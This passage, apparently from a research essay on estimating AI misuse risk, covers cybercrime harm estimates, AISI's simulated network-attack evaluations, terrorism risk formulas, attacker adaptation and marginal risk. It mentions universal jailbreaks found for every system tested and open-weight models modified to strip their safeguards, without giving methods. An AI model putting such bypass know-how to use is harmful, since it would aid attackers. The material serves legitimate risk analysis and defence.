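| Skilled intruders' extra attempts never succeed | $49.9 billion | 2.0% |
| Skilled intruders' extra attempts always succeed | $79.9 billion | 1.3% |
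| AI defences cancel half the added harm in the first two groups | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
| Existing attackers in the first three groups reach the same success rates as the extra attempts | $164 billion | 0.6% |

The last row matters because the calculation applies the higher success rates only to extra attempts. It assumes that the people behind the original 80 million phishing attempts get no benefit from AI, although they could use the same model. If their success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would cost another $16 billion.

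The estimate for public access stays far above $1 billion in every row, and this is the conclusion Anterola and colleagues defend most firmly. The 1.5% figure is much less certain. The AI model's measured capability also has surprisingly little influence on it, because the first two groups account for 73% of the added harm and all of their success rates are judgements rather than measurements.

Loss statistics would not settle the matter either, because an extra $67.9 billion would raise losses by about 14%, and even a 20% rise would be too small to detect.

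### A yearly total and a single-incident law

The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that covers the risk of an incident causing more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths. The law counts damage from a single incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues add up the damage from a year of mostly small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as an order of magnitude.

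The two measures can give very different answers. It would take 100,000 successful phishing attacks at $10,000 each to reach $1 billion, and no single one would come close to the legal trigger. Only the two state-level pathways average more than $1 billion per success, and on the paper's inputs, AI would add one successful attack of either kind about every 380 years. Attacks through software suppliers average $500 million, and AI would add about one every three years. If a tenth of those exceeded the $1 billion legal trigger, AI would add one such incident about every 27 years. The paper gives only average damage per success, which isn't enough to calculate the true share.

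The inputs imply about seven successful state-level attacks a year without AI, averaging either $3 billion or $10 billion each. Attacks that costly would be hard to miss, so comparing these figures with the public record would test the baseline.

### Newer models on the same test

The 60% success rate comes from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test AI models. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI reports 3 successes in 10 on The Last Ones, while Anterola and colleagues use 2 in 10 from OpenAI's report. The difference means little with so few attempts, since 2 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

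Later models have done better. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the entire attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic has since released stronger models. Even a perfect success rate would lower the permitted exposure only from 1.5% to 1.3%, as the table of assumptions shows.

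The lead over open-weight models matters more. The Decoder puts it at about seven months on this test, though AISI considers the evidence weak because it comes from few scenarios. If the lag holds, a developer that restricts a model to vetted users gains about seven months before attackers can download something similar, and a fixed multiplier for vetted access doesn't account for that time limit.

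The success rate in a simulation also differs from a real attack's chance of success, because the simulated attacks start after the intruder has gained access, and AISI notes that the networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Anterola and colleagues get a much lower figure, 8.4%, when they multiply SaferAI's step-by-step probabilities for ransomware. Those probabilities are for attackers without AI, which explains some of the gap, but the researchers leave the sevenfold difference as an open question.

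A larger set of simulations would at least reduce the statistical error. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes 1,148 simulated networks, built from 287 attack chains in four settings each. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 23.5% of the attacks when it was told which services and flaws to target. The margin of error on that figure is about 2.5 to 5 percentage points, depending on how similar the four versions of each chain are. Of the runs that reached the first objective, between 53% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 75.5% (Kimi K3) went on to complete the attack. Each run was limited to one hour, so an attacker with more time might do better.

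### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues use the same equation for biological attacks, with deaths in place of dollars, but don't assign values to its terms. For cybercrime, analysts can compare each term with observations such as breach reports or simulated attacks. For biology, they consider the yearly number of sophisticated attacks to be effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete attack from which to estimate the chance of success, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can test the estimates against real events.

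Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but an upper limit can't show how much an AI model adds to it.

There is also no biological equivalent of The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues wanted an indicator that covered the whole attack, had been validated by several organisations and left the best models room to score higher. No biological test they examined met all three conditions. Tests of written knowledge cover mainly the early stages, where models already score highly. Uplift trials come closest to covering a whole attack, but they are small and not standardised. Reflection AI's trial, for example, covered a single pathogen, and its results included a significant outlier.

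Even the structure of the calculation is uncertain. Multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage of an attack assumes that each stage has only one route, but some can have several. If a stage has three independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An analyst who counted only one route would put it at 10%. Experts disagree about how often such alternatives exist in practice, which may depend on the attacker's skill.

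Anterola and colleagues want experts to estimate AI's effect on each stage separately, especially the physical bottlenecks, before anyone sets a numerical limit. A consortium led by FAR.AI is working on such estimates, with SaferAI responsible for the risk modelling.

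## How attackers' responses to defences change the estimate

When analysts compare safeguards with an expected-harm model, they usually keep the number of attempts the same. But people planning an attack can see many of the defences and may change their plans. American risk analysts argued about how to allow for this in the years after 2006, when the government was assessing terrorism with a close relative of the expected-harm formula:

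risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does.

### A formula that works for floods

The National Research Council's 2010 review traces the formula to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames and finds that it still works well for natural hazards. For a flood, threat is the yearly chance that the river reaches a given flow, and vulnerability is the chance that the levee then fails. An attacker, unlike a river, can look for the weakest defence.

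For terrorism, the council thought the formula useful for breaking risk into parts but "not an adequate calculation tool". Threat, vulnerability and consequence usually depend on one another when people choose the target. Analysts can allow for some of this with conditional probabilities, such as the chance of success given that an attacker has picked a particular site. They have much more difficulty allowing for feedback, in which a new defence changes which site the attacker picks.

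In practice, some officials dropped the terms that were hard to estimate. The Federal Emergency Management Agency didn't have the staff to assess every grant applicant, so it set vulnerability to 1 in its formulas. It also gave threat little weight. The council concluded that the agency was more or less ranking places by population.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. These correlations can reverse a ranking. Suppose two power stations, North and South, each have guards on half of all days. An attack succeeds 10% of the time on guarded days and 90% on unguarded days, so average vulnerability is 50% at both. North's attackers don't know the guards' rota, but South's attackers do and always come on an unguarded day, so their attacks succeed 90% of the time.

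| Station | Attacks per year | Successes per year by the formula | Actual successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| South | 0.08 | 0.040 | 0.072 |

The formula ranks North first, although South suffers 44% more successful attacks. Cox also objects that risks calculated this way don't add up across targets. For example, an attacker who can carry out only one attack can't strike both stations. Cox adds that a ranking doesn't show a defender how to divide a budget.

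### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk, to help the government decide where to spend money on defence. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the method. The analysts drew an event tree, a branching diagram of the steps from a group's decision to attack to the casualties. Dozens of weapons experts supplied probabilities for the branches, including the group's choice of target and agent.

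The National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised DHS not to base decisions on it. The experts had estimated the probability of terrorists' decisions in the same way as the probability of earthquakes. The Council's main objection was that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

Parnell and colleagues, who sat on the council's committee, illustrate this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using the same method beforehand would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to airliners as the weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is weaker than it seems, because any plot described in enough detail is improbable, and the total risk across all plots can still be large. But it does show why such numbers are a poor guide to which plot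 to defend against, since attackers choose their plots deliberately.

DHS (2008) rejected much of this in a reply to the council's draft. It said that its experts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions in giving their probabilities, and that only one of the mathematical errors alleged in the draft was real and it did not affect the results. A simpler scoring method had also confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but both methods draw on the same department's view of terrorists, so an error in that view could affect both.

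The reply did not persuade the Department of Health and Human Services, which prepares the country for a biological attack. The department declined to rely on the 2006 assessment or its 2008 successor, partly because it had received only a document, so its staff couldn't change an assumption and see the effect.

### An attacker who does some research

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates the dispute with a small example. An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance, and both sides know this. Either attack kills a million people if it works. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack and cut its deaths to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths from each to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, and so chooses the attack that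 is more likely to work.

With no further information, the attacker chooses B, which would kill an expected 600,000 people if undefended. Defending only B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 of them, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the defender should protect only B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B and is certain to succeed. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which still works 30% of the time. The expected savings are:

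- defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives
- splitting the defence: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000 lives

Splitting now saves 36,000 more. The defender was right about the 30% and the 60% but wrong to expect the attacker to act on the same information. The attacker has a 40% chance of trying Attack A, which looked as if it would never happen.

Research changes what the defender should protect only if it could change what the attacker would choose. If research could only put B's chance of success at 40% or 80%, and A's at 25% or 35%, the attacker would choose B in every case, and the defender should still protect B.

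Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can investigate both attacks and prefers A if both will work. This attacker tries A 30% of the time, tries B 42% of the time and otherwise gives up. They say the defender's risk is lowest in this case because sometimes no attack takes place. Their figures don't support this if risk means expected deaths. The fully informed attacker succeeds whenever at least one attack will work, which is 1 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 72% of the time, compared with 60% for an attacker who does no research. Research eliminates failed attempts but makes successful ones more frequent, so harm can rise even when there are fewer attempts.

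### Forecasts that change what attackers do

If attackers can read the defender's forecast, it can affect what they do. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker might avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoid the bottom two because they seem too hard, and choose the third. Brown and Cox call such a forecast self-defeating because the attacks it ranked most likely now have no chance of happening.

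An attacker who is unsure what will work might choose whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. The forecast would then be self-fulfilling, so the experts would correctly predict the attacker's choice even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

Keeping the analysis secret prevents both effects, but it doesn't help with attackers who do their own research or who wait. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% each day, and an attacker can observe it. An attacker who strikes on the first day it reaches 50% will succeed 75% of the time, after an average of two days, while one who waits for 90% will succeed 95% of the time, after an average of ten. An analyst therefore can't give a single figure for vulnerability without knowing how patient the attacker is.

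### Choosing a defence over a set of probabilities

Brown and Cox's remedy is to stop looking for a single attack probability. The defender lists the probabilities that are consistent with what is known, which they call an uncertainty set, and picks the defence whose worst result over that set is least bad. This is known as robust optimisation. For their example, the expected deaths are:

| What the attacker can find out | Defend A | Defend B | Split |
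|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Worst case | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defence has the best worst-case outcome and doesn't depend on a guess about the attacker's research. However, it results in an extra 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing.

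A defender willing to estimate the chance that the attacker can investigate B might choose differently. Considering only the first two rows, defending B leads to fewer expected deaths unless that chance is above 62.5%. Robust choice doesn't require this estimate, but the defender still has to decide which rows to include in the table. If they include every row they can imagine, they will end up planning for the worst one.

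### Reassessing after each change

Ezell and colleagues, two of whom had earlier advised DHS on its reply to the council, defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argue that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorism as much as for earthquakes. An attack probability therefore describes what attackers are likely to do given present defences, and analysts can reassess it whenever the defences change.

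This is coherent and is enough to describe the risk today, but it is less help to someone choosing a new defence, who needs to know how attackers will respond. Suppose the attacker in the example wants to kill as many people as possible, can see the defences and does no research. If the defender protects B, the attacker can expect 60,000 deaths from B and 300,000 from A, and so chooses A. If the defender then protects A instead, the attacker goes back to B and can expect 600,000. A defender who always protects against the last attack would lose an average of 450,000 people each time, compared with 120,000 if the defence were split.

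Analysts could estimate the probability of attack under each proposed defence in advance, instead of revising the estimate each time the attacker adapts. To do this, they would have to predict how the attacker will respond, as the critics wanted.

In a later letter, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answer that analysts can't take account of knowledge that only the attackers have. They point to an invented record of past attacks from their first paper:

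| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups. A looks more dangerous overall only because the elite attackers mostly used it, so an analyst who sees only the bottom row will think that the defender is four times as vulnerable to A as to B. If better protection against A drove everyone to B, and these success rates held, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. AI companies' misuse reports could mislead in the same way. A model with many recorded cases of successful misuse may have weak safeguards, or it may attract users with more skill.

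Ezell also complained that toy examples don't show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox correctly reply that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The examples show that the formula can pick the wrong defence, but not how often it does.

Brown and Cox's argument about missing knowledge proves less than they suggest. The defender in the first example could work out that attack A had a 40% chance of happening by knowing that the attacker could investigate B, without knowing what that research would find. Analysts can sometimes find out whether an attacker can investigate an option, and Brown and Cox say that modelling what the attacker may learn is possible and worthwhile. Attack probabilities can therefore be meaningful statements about present knowledge, as Ezell and colleagues argue, although Brown and Cox are right that such a statement can't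 by itself justify a choice of defence.

The two sides also disagreed about whether forecasts of conflict are reliable. Ezell cited a US military forecasting system with a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that simple models could nearly meet that target using little more than recent events and facts such as population. Models that only project the recent past miss every new outbreak. A yearly reassessment of AI misuse would have the same weakness if it relied mainly on the previous year's cases.

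### Modelling the attacker's choice

The council proposed three kinds of model that calculate the attacker's action. The first is a decision tree that treats both sides' choices as decisions and everything else as chance. The second is a three-level model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the best attack, and the defender responds with whatever the investment paid for. The third is a game in which the consequences vary at random.

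The simplest version has two levels. For each possible defence, the analyst works out the attacker's best response, then chooses the defence that leaves the least harm. Applied to attacks A and B, with no research by the attacker, it gives these expected deaths:

| Defence | Attacker wants to succeed | Attacker wants to kill as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Protect A | 600,000 (attacks B) | 600,000 (attacks B) |
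| Protect B | 60,000 (attacks B) | 300,000 (attacks A) |
| Split | 120,000 (attacks B) | 120,000 (attacks B) |

Protecting B is best against the first attacker, and splitting is best against the second. Using the model no longer requires a probability of attack, but it does require knowing what the attacker wants.

DHS similarly objected that a model in which terrorists always choose the deadliest option becomes worst-case planning. Such a model also assumes that terrorists can tell which option is deadliest, which the government sometimes can't do even with its simulations. The model should use the consequences that terrorists expect, but no such data exist. This is a serious problem for biological attacks, where known groups have had reasons to avoid the deadliest weapons.

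*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a compromise called adversarial risk analysis, which combines game theory with risk analysis but drops the usual assumption that the two sides know each other's aims and information. The defender still has to judge what the attacker is likely to do, but can be explicit about uncertainty over the attacker's motives.

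Game models have worked best on problems where attackers' motives matter least. The council reports that students at the US Naval Postgraduate School have completed more than 100 studies of power grids, railways and other networks. In some of these studies, the students looked for the attack that would disrupt the network most. Among types of AI misuse, fraud is probably the best candidate for these models, because we can fairly safely assume that fraudsters want money and will go where they can make the most.

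### Deterrence and waiting

An AI safeguard might deter people from attempting an attack, whereas a pressure tank's shutdown system doesn't make the outlet valve less likely to stick. If the safeguard stops nine in ten attempts and half of potential attackers don't try because of its reputation, successful attacks using the model's help fall 20-fold instead of tenfold. A red team would measure only the tenfold reduction, and people who never try leave no record.

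Brown and Cox suggest that defenders could sometimes reduce the threat by publishing credible information about their countermeasures. Publishing can also help attackers choose a model. FAR.AI's cost estimates for universal jailbreaks might deter someone from attacking the best-protected models, but they would also show that person which model to use instead.

Attackers can also wait for a new jailbreak or a better open-weight model. Suppose open-weight models stay seven months behind the best restricted ones, as on AISI's cyberattack test. Suppose also that a project would take 12 months with today's open-weight models and four months with a restricted model. An attacker who can't get the restricted model could wait seven months for an open equivalent and finish after 11 months, a month sooner than by starting now.

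Restricting the model has then delayed the attack by seven months. This delay helps because defenders can prepare and some people will lose interest, but it also distorts the observed attempt rate. If ten people a year normally start such a project and all of them wait, analysts will see no attempts for seven months and then about six extra ones at once. Anyone who estimates the rate during those seven months will greatly overestimate how well the restriction prevents attacks.

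### Moving to another model

An attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards may not need to wait, because another model may already be good enough. Take the middle case from the rebuilt risk graph, with ten attempts a year, a 0.0001 chance of success without AI and an uplift of 20. The safeguard fails on one attempt in 200. Let s be the share of blocked attackers who switch to an unprotected model and U₂ the uplift that this second model gives them. The expected number of successes per year is

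0.001 × [0.005 × 20 + 0.995 × (s × U₂ + 1 − s)].

Without the safeguard it would be 0.02.

| Blocked attackers who switch | Successes if the other model's uplift is 10 | Successes if it is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0011 (18 times fewer) | 0.0011 (18 times fewer) |
| 30% | 0.0038 (5.3 times fewer) | 0.0062 (3.2 times fewer) |
| All | 0.010 (half as many) | 0.018 (10% fewer) |

The safeguard is equally strong in every cell, but its value depends mostly on models that its developer doesn't control. The exposure multipliers that Anterola and colleagues use for release conditions also have no term for switching, so their estimate of the harm from one model assumes that a person refused access to it would do nothing else.

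Some evidence suggests that the alternatives can be nearly as capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) recounts OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025. On questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. However, similar test scores don't guarantee that the models would give attackers similar uplift.

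The safeguards on open-weight models are a minor obstacle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that attackers don't have to do this themselves, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model. They also note that running and adapting the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Some blocked attackers would therefore be unable to switch, at least to those models.

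### Marginal risk

AI companies often deal with switching by considering marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, such as the models attackers can already get. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that the company considers its competitors' models. If a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, a company might weaken its own safeguards.

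The logic is sound for one decision at a time. In the last row of the table, removing the safeguard when everyone can switch to a model with an uplift of 18 would add only 0.002 successful attacks a year. But the total risk can rise much more when several companies reason this way. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models with an uplift of 20, and attackers can use either. If both keep safeguards that fail on one attempt in 200, attackers succeed about 0.0012 times a year. If one company drops its safeguards, they succeed 0.02 times a year, about 17 times as often. The other company can then correctly calculate that dropping its own would add nothing. Once it does, neither company can reduce the risk by acting alone, and each has a marginal risk of zero.

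GovAI also doubts that companies can do the calculation reliably, because it is hard to measure a rival's model or to be sure that its safeguards are weaker. Accidents such as bad medical advice don't involve switching. They increase with the number of users, so weaker safeguards would make them more common whatever competitors do.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks and judged that releasing it would add little risk, partly because other open-weight models were already comparable. They couldn't give every rival the same harmful training, which probably made their own model look more dangerous. But they compared only test scores, which could understate the risk added by a model that is easier to adapt or makes fewer things up. They warn that a series of releases could together create a high level of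 risk even if each added little, and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argue that the amount of testing an open-weight model needs depends on how it compares with models already available. A model that surpasses the best closed models should get the most thorough checks, while one well below them can have lighter checks. They say that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. They also want developers to periodically review the total risk from successive releases. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and then more widely and through its servers. It released the downloadable weights only after further safety evaluations.

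Fixing the baseline at a particular date stops it from rising. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as choosing between this kind of standard and marginal risk. A fixed baseline counts all the uplift since that date, so neither of the two companies could report a risk of zero. But it overstates what one company can achieve by holding back when attackers have an equally good alternative. A company needs the fixed baseline to judge whether the total risk is acceptable, and the marginal figure to judge what its own decision would change.

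Companies can also commit to act regardless of what their rivals do, but these commitments are hard to keep in a competitive market. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from earlier commitments to pause. It also asks the company to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

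A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so a mistake about the baseline, the help attackers could get elsewhere, is permanent. Suppose a developer publishes weights because a rival's poorly protected online service already offers the same help. If the rival fixes its safeguards a month later, the published weights become the easiest source of that help.

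## Whether numerical probabilities of deliberate misuse are meaningful

Every estimate of misuse so far has needed a figure for how many people will try, and some engineers think no such figure has any meaning. Their objection raises three separate questions, which are whether a probability of deliberate misuse exists, whether anyone can estimate it well, and whether an estimate would help somebody make a decision. Even a rough estimate is good enough for a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice.

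### Five levels of what is possible

In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin considers a flaw that can put software into a dangerous state. While nobody knows about the flaw, the software reaches that state only by accident, and engineers can treat the frequency of such accidents as a probability. Once somebody knows how to trigger the flaw, harm depends on whether that person wants to trigger it. An attacker might, for example, want to do damage after quarrelling with a lover, and Ladkin concludes that engineering has no concepts for calculating the probability of that.

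He also gives the example of a device that protects a building's wiring and, in the owner's experience, malfunctions about once a year. An intruder reprograms it to malfunction, the owner resets it, and the intruder reprograms it again the next day. The device now malfunctions daily, but the safety analysis is still based on a rate of once a year.

Ladkin replaces likelihood with five levels, which describe how many barriers an attacker still faces:

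| Level | What attackers have | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because nobody knows about the flaw | To discover it |
| 2 | Knowledge of the flaw | A working way to exploit it |
| 3 | A working exploit | A way to get it into the system, if the attack has to run inside |
| 4 | A way in as well | To install the exploit |
| 5 | An exploit already installed | To run it |

An attack from outside, which uses only the system's normal services, can't go above level 3 because the attacker has nothing to install. Ladkin combines the level with the severity of the harm and notes whether the attack runs automatically or needs a person to launch it. He calls the result "possibilistic" because it describes how easily someone could cause the harm and leaves out how likely anyone is to do so.

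These levels fit AI misuse only partly. A jailbreak is an exploit, and when somebody finds one, the developer can see that its model has moved up a level. But most jailbreaks use the model's ordinary service, so level 3 is the top of the scale. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, which would put all those systems at level 3, whether an expert needed ten minutes or seven hours. Like attack-potential scores, the levels also leave out how many people want to cause the harm.

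Ladkin doesn't avoid likelihood entirely either. He says the chances of harm are "enormously higher" once an exploit exists, which compares probabilities without giving numbers. It is harder to dismiss his narrower point that people's motives can change while the equipment stays the same, so an estimate that includes motives can go out of date without any engineer noticing.

### What an approval authority can accept

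Braband objects that targeted attacks aren't random, and that subjective probabilities are hard to deal with in railway safety, where people's lives are at stake and an authority has to approve the assessment. Braband contrasts this with a company making an economic decision, which can use whatever probabilities it finds convincing to look for the option that will probably turn out best.

Two suppliers could submit the same signalling system with attack probabilities that differ by a factor of 100, and the authority would have no record to show which was right. Each supplier would also have a reason to prefer a low number. Braband notes that the security standard ISO 27005 uses the word "likelihood" instead of "probability". This doesn't give the authority anything more to check, because the result still depends on a subjective choice of scale, as Braband acknowledges.

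The argument about randomness is weaker. The top card of a shuffled pack is already fixed, but a player who hasn't seen it can reasonably give it a one in four chance of being a heart. An attacker's plans may be just as fixed. The uncertainty comes from the limits of what the analyst knows, although the analyst has nothing as informative as a standard pack of cards on which to base a probability.

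### Probability as a degree of belief

On the subjective view, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, a probability is the strength of a person's belief. One way to measure it is by the price the person considers fair for a bet. Someone who gives an attack a 30% chance this year should consider $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens.

The prices also have to be consistent. Someone who paid $30 for that ticket and $80 for another that pays $100 if there is no attack would spend $110 and get back $100 whether or not an attack happened.

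A probability of misuse therefore exists whenever somebody has a consistent opinion about it. This is a low standard, since one analyst can put the probability at 0.01% and another at 10% without either being inconsistent. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes two earlier writers who wanted more than consistency. John Stuart Mill thought probabilities had no real value unless they came from plenty of reliable data, and John Maynard Keynes wrote of some matters that "We simply do not know." Consistent prices don't answer their objection, which is about evidence.

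### What happens when analysts use words

Leaving out numbers can hide disagreement. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was alarmed because he had assumed much lower odds.

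Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him. The lowest answer was about 20% and the highest about 80%.

Such misunderstandings can have serious consequences. Friedman and colleagues describe how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were good.

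Kent's remedy was to attach numbers to five phrases, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). He reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could state, and wanted analysts to use it without adjectives. Ladkin's position is similar, but Kent withheld odds only when there was no evidence. He was willing to give odds on Yugoslavia even though the Soviet leaders might not yet have decided what to do.

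The lowest phrase on his list covers probabilities down to about 2%. Many estimates of catastrophic misuse are well below that, so an analyst who used his list would describe an annual risk of one in 100 and an annual risk of one in 100,000 in the same words.

### Steady rates and unpredictable people

Even if Ladkin's quarrelling attacker is unpredictable, the combined behaviour of a large population of such people may be predictable. If a million people each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of committing a fraud this year, there would usually be between 940 and 1,060 frauds. Similarly, an insurer can price theft cover without knowing whose car a thief will take.

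Real crime totals also change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. The institute's panel of AI experts gave median forecasts for 2031 of $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These are forecasts of deliberate wrongdoing that anyone will be able to check against the FBI's figures.

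Averages are much less steady for rare attacks. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give an American's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack as one in 3.5 million, based on the years 1970 to 2007. Most of the deaths in that period happened on 11 September 2001, so an analyst who did the same calculation in 2000 would have found a far lower risk. When somebody attempts a kind of attack only once in 20 years, there are too few attempts to average.

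### Judgement in ordinary safety engineering

Safety engineers also rely on judgement. A team using a risk graph must judge how often people will be near the tank and whether they could escape, and raising the exposure estimate from 9% to 10% can help change the result by two integrity levels. IEC 61508 lets manufacturers claim a failure probability for software partly because they followed good practice. Ladkin himself says that engineers often estimate the frequency of hazards from experience. Approval authorities accept these practices, so Braband can't be objecting to judgement itself.

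An engineer who expects a valve to stick once in 50 years will probably learn from experience if it sticks once in five, but an analyst who misjudges the number of would-be bioterrorists by the same factor of ten may never discover the error. Before trusting the analyst's estimate, an authority would need other evidence that the analyst is good at this kind of forecast.

### Forecasters' records

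Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked this for 1,514 forecasts from about six years of Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, but they were too cautious, whereas the political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had been too confident. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) found the same caution in about 2,000 forecasts that gave probabilities in words.

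This is a good record, but mostly of ordinary events. The paper's statistics imply that the events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time. The analysts' scale had no value between 0 and 10%, so they couldn't have distinguished a 0.3% risk from a 3% one. Mandel and Barnes also adjusted the forecasts to make them more accurate. Their best formula turns 10% into about 0.8%. A slightly less accurate version, limited to the values on the analysts' scale, turns it into zero, so a government that used this version would disregard any 10% warning of a catastrophic attack.

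Friedman and colleagues analyzed a much larger set of 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament on world politics between 2011 and 2015. When they replaced the forecasters' percentages with broad categories, like those that common probability phrases express, the forecasts became less accurate. The Early Warning Project's *When it comes to forecasting put a number on it* reports Friedman's comment that precise numbers helped most with very rare events, such as mass atrocities.

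American intelligence guidelines divide the probability scale into seven equal parts, so the lowest covers 0 to 14%. A reader who took the middle of that range would turn a forecast of 0.3% into 7%, more than 20 times the original forecast. The tournament therefore shows that numbers preserve information that words lose, but not that a forecast of 0.3% is close to the truth.

Scoring such forecasts requires a sharply defined event. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares experts' predictions with outcomes for events such as election disputes leading to violence that kills more than ten people nationwide. Mandel and Barnes had to set aside about a fifth of their numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous. Forecasts of "serious AI misuse" would be hard to score for the same reason.

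Researchers can test forecasts of rare events by pooling many of them. Suppose forecasters give a 0.3% chance to each of 200 unrelated events. If the true chance were 1.5%, at least one would happen 95% of the time, so the forecasters' error would probably show. But skill at predicting coups may not carry over to epidemics, and forecasts of slow changes take a long time to score. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts about national borders and nuclear weapons made in 1988 and 1997, some of which nobody could fully score until 2022.

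According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but conditional questions remain a challenge. Decisions about misuse depend on conditional questions, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the chance of an attack. Forecasts of catastrophes also differ between models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models gave probabilities between 1.5% and 7.5% for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050. The median human expert gave 2% on a similar question.

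### The 2025 study of biological risk

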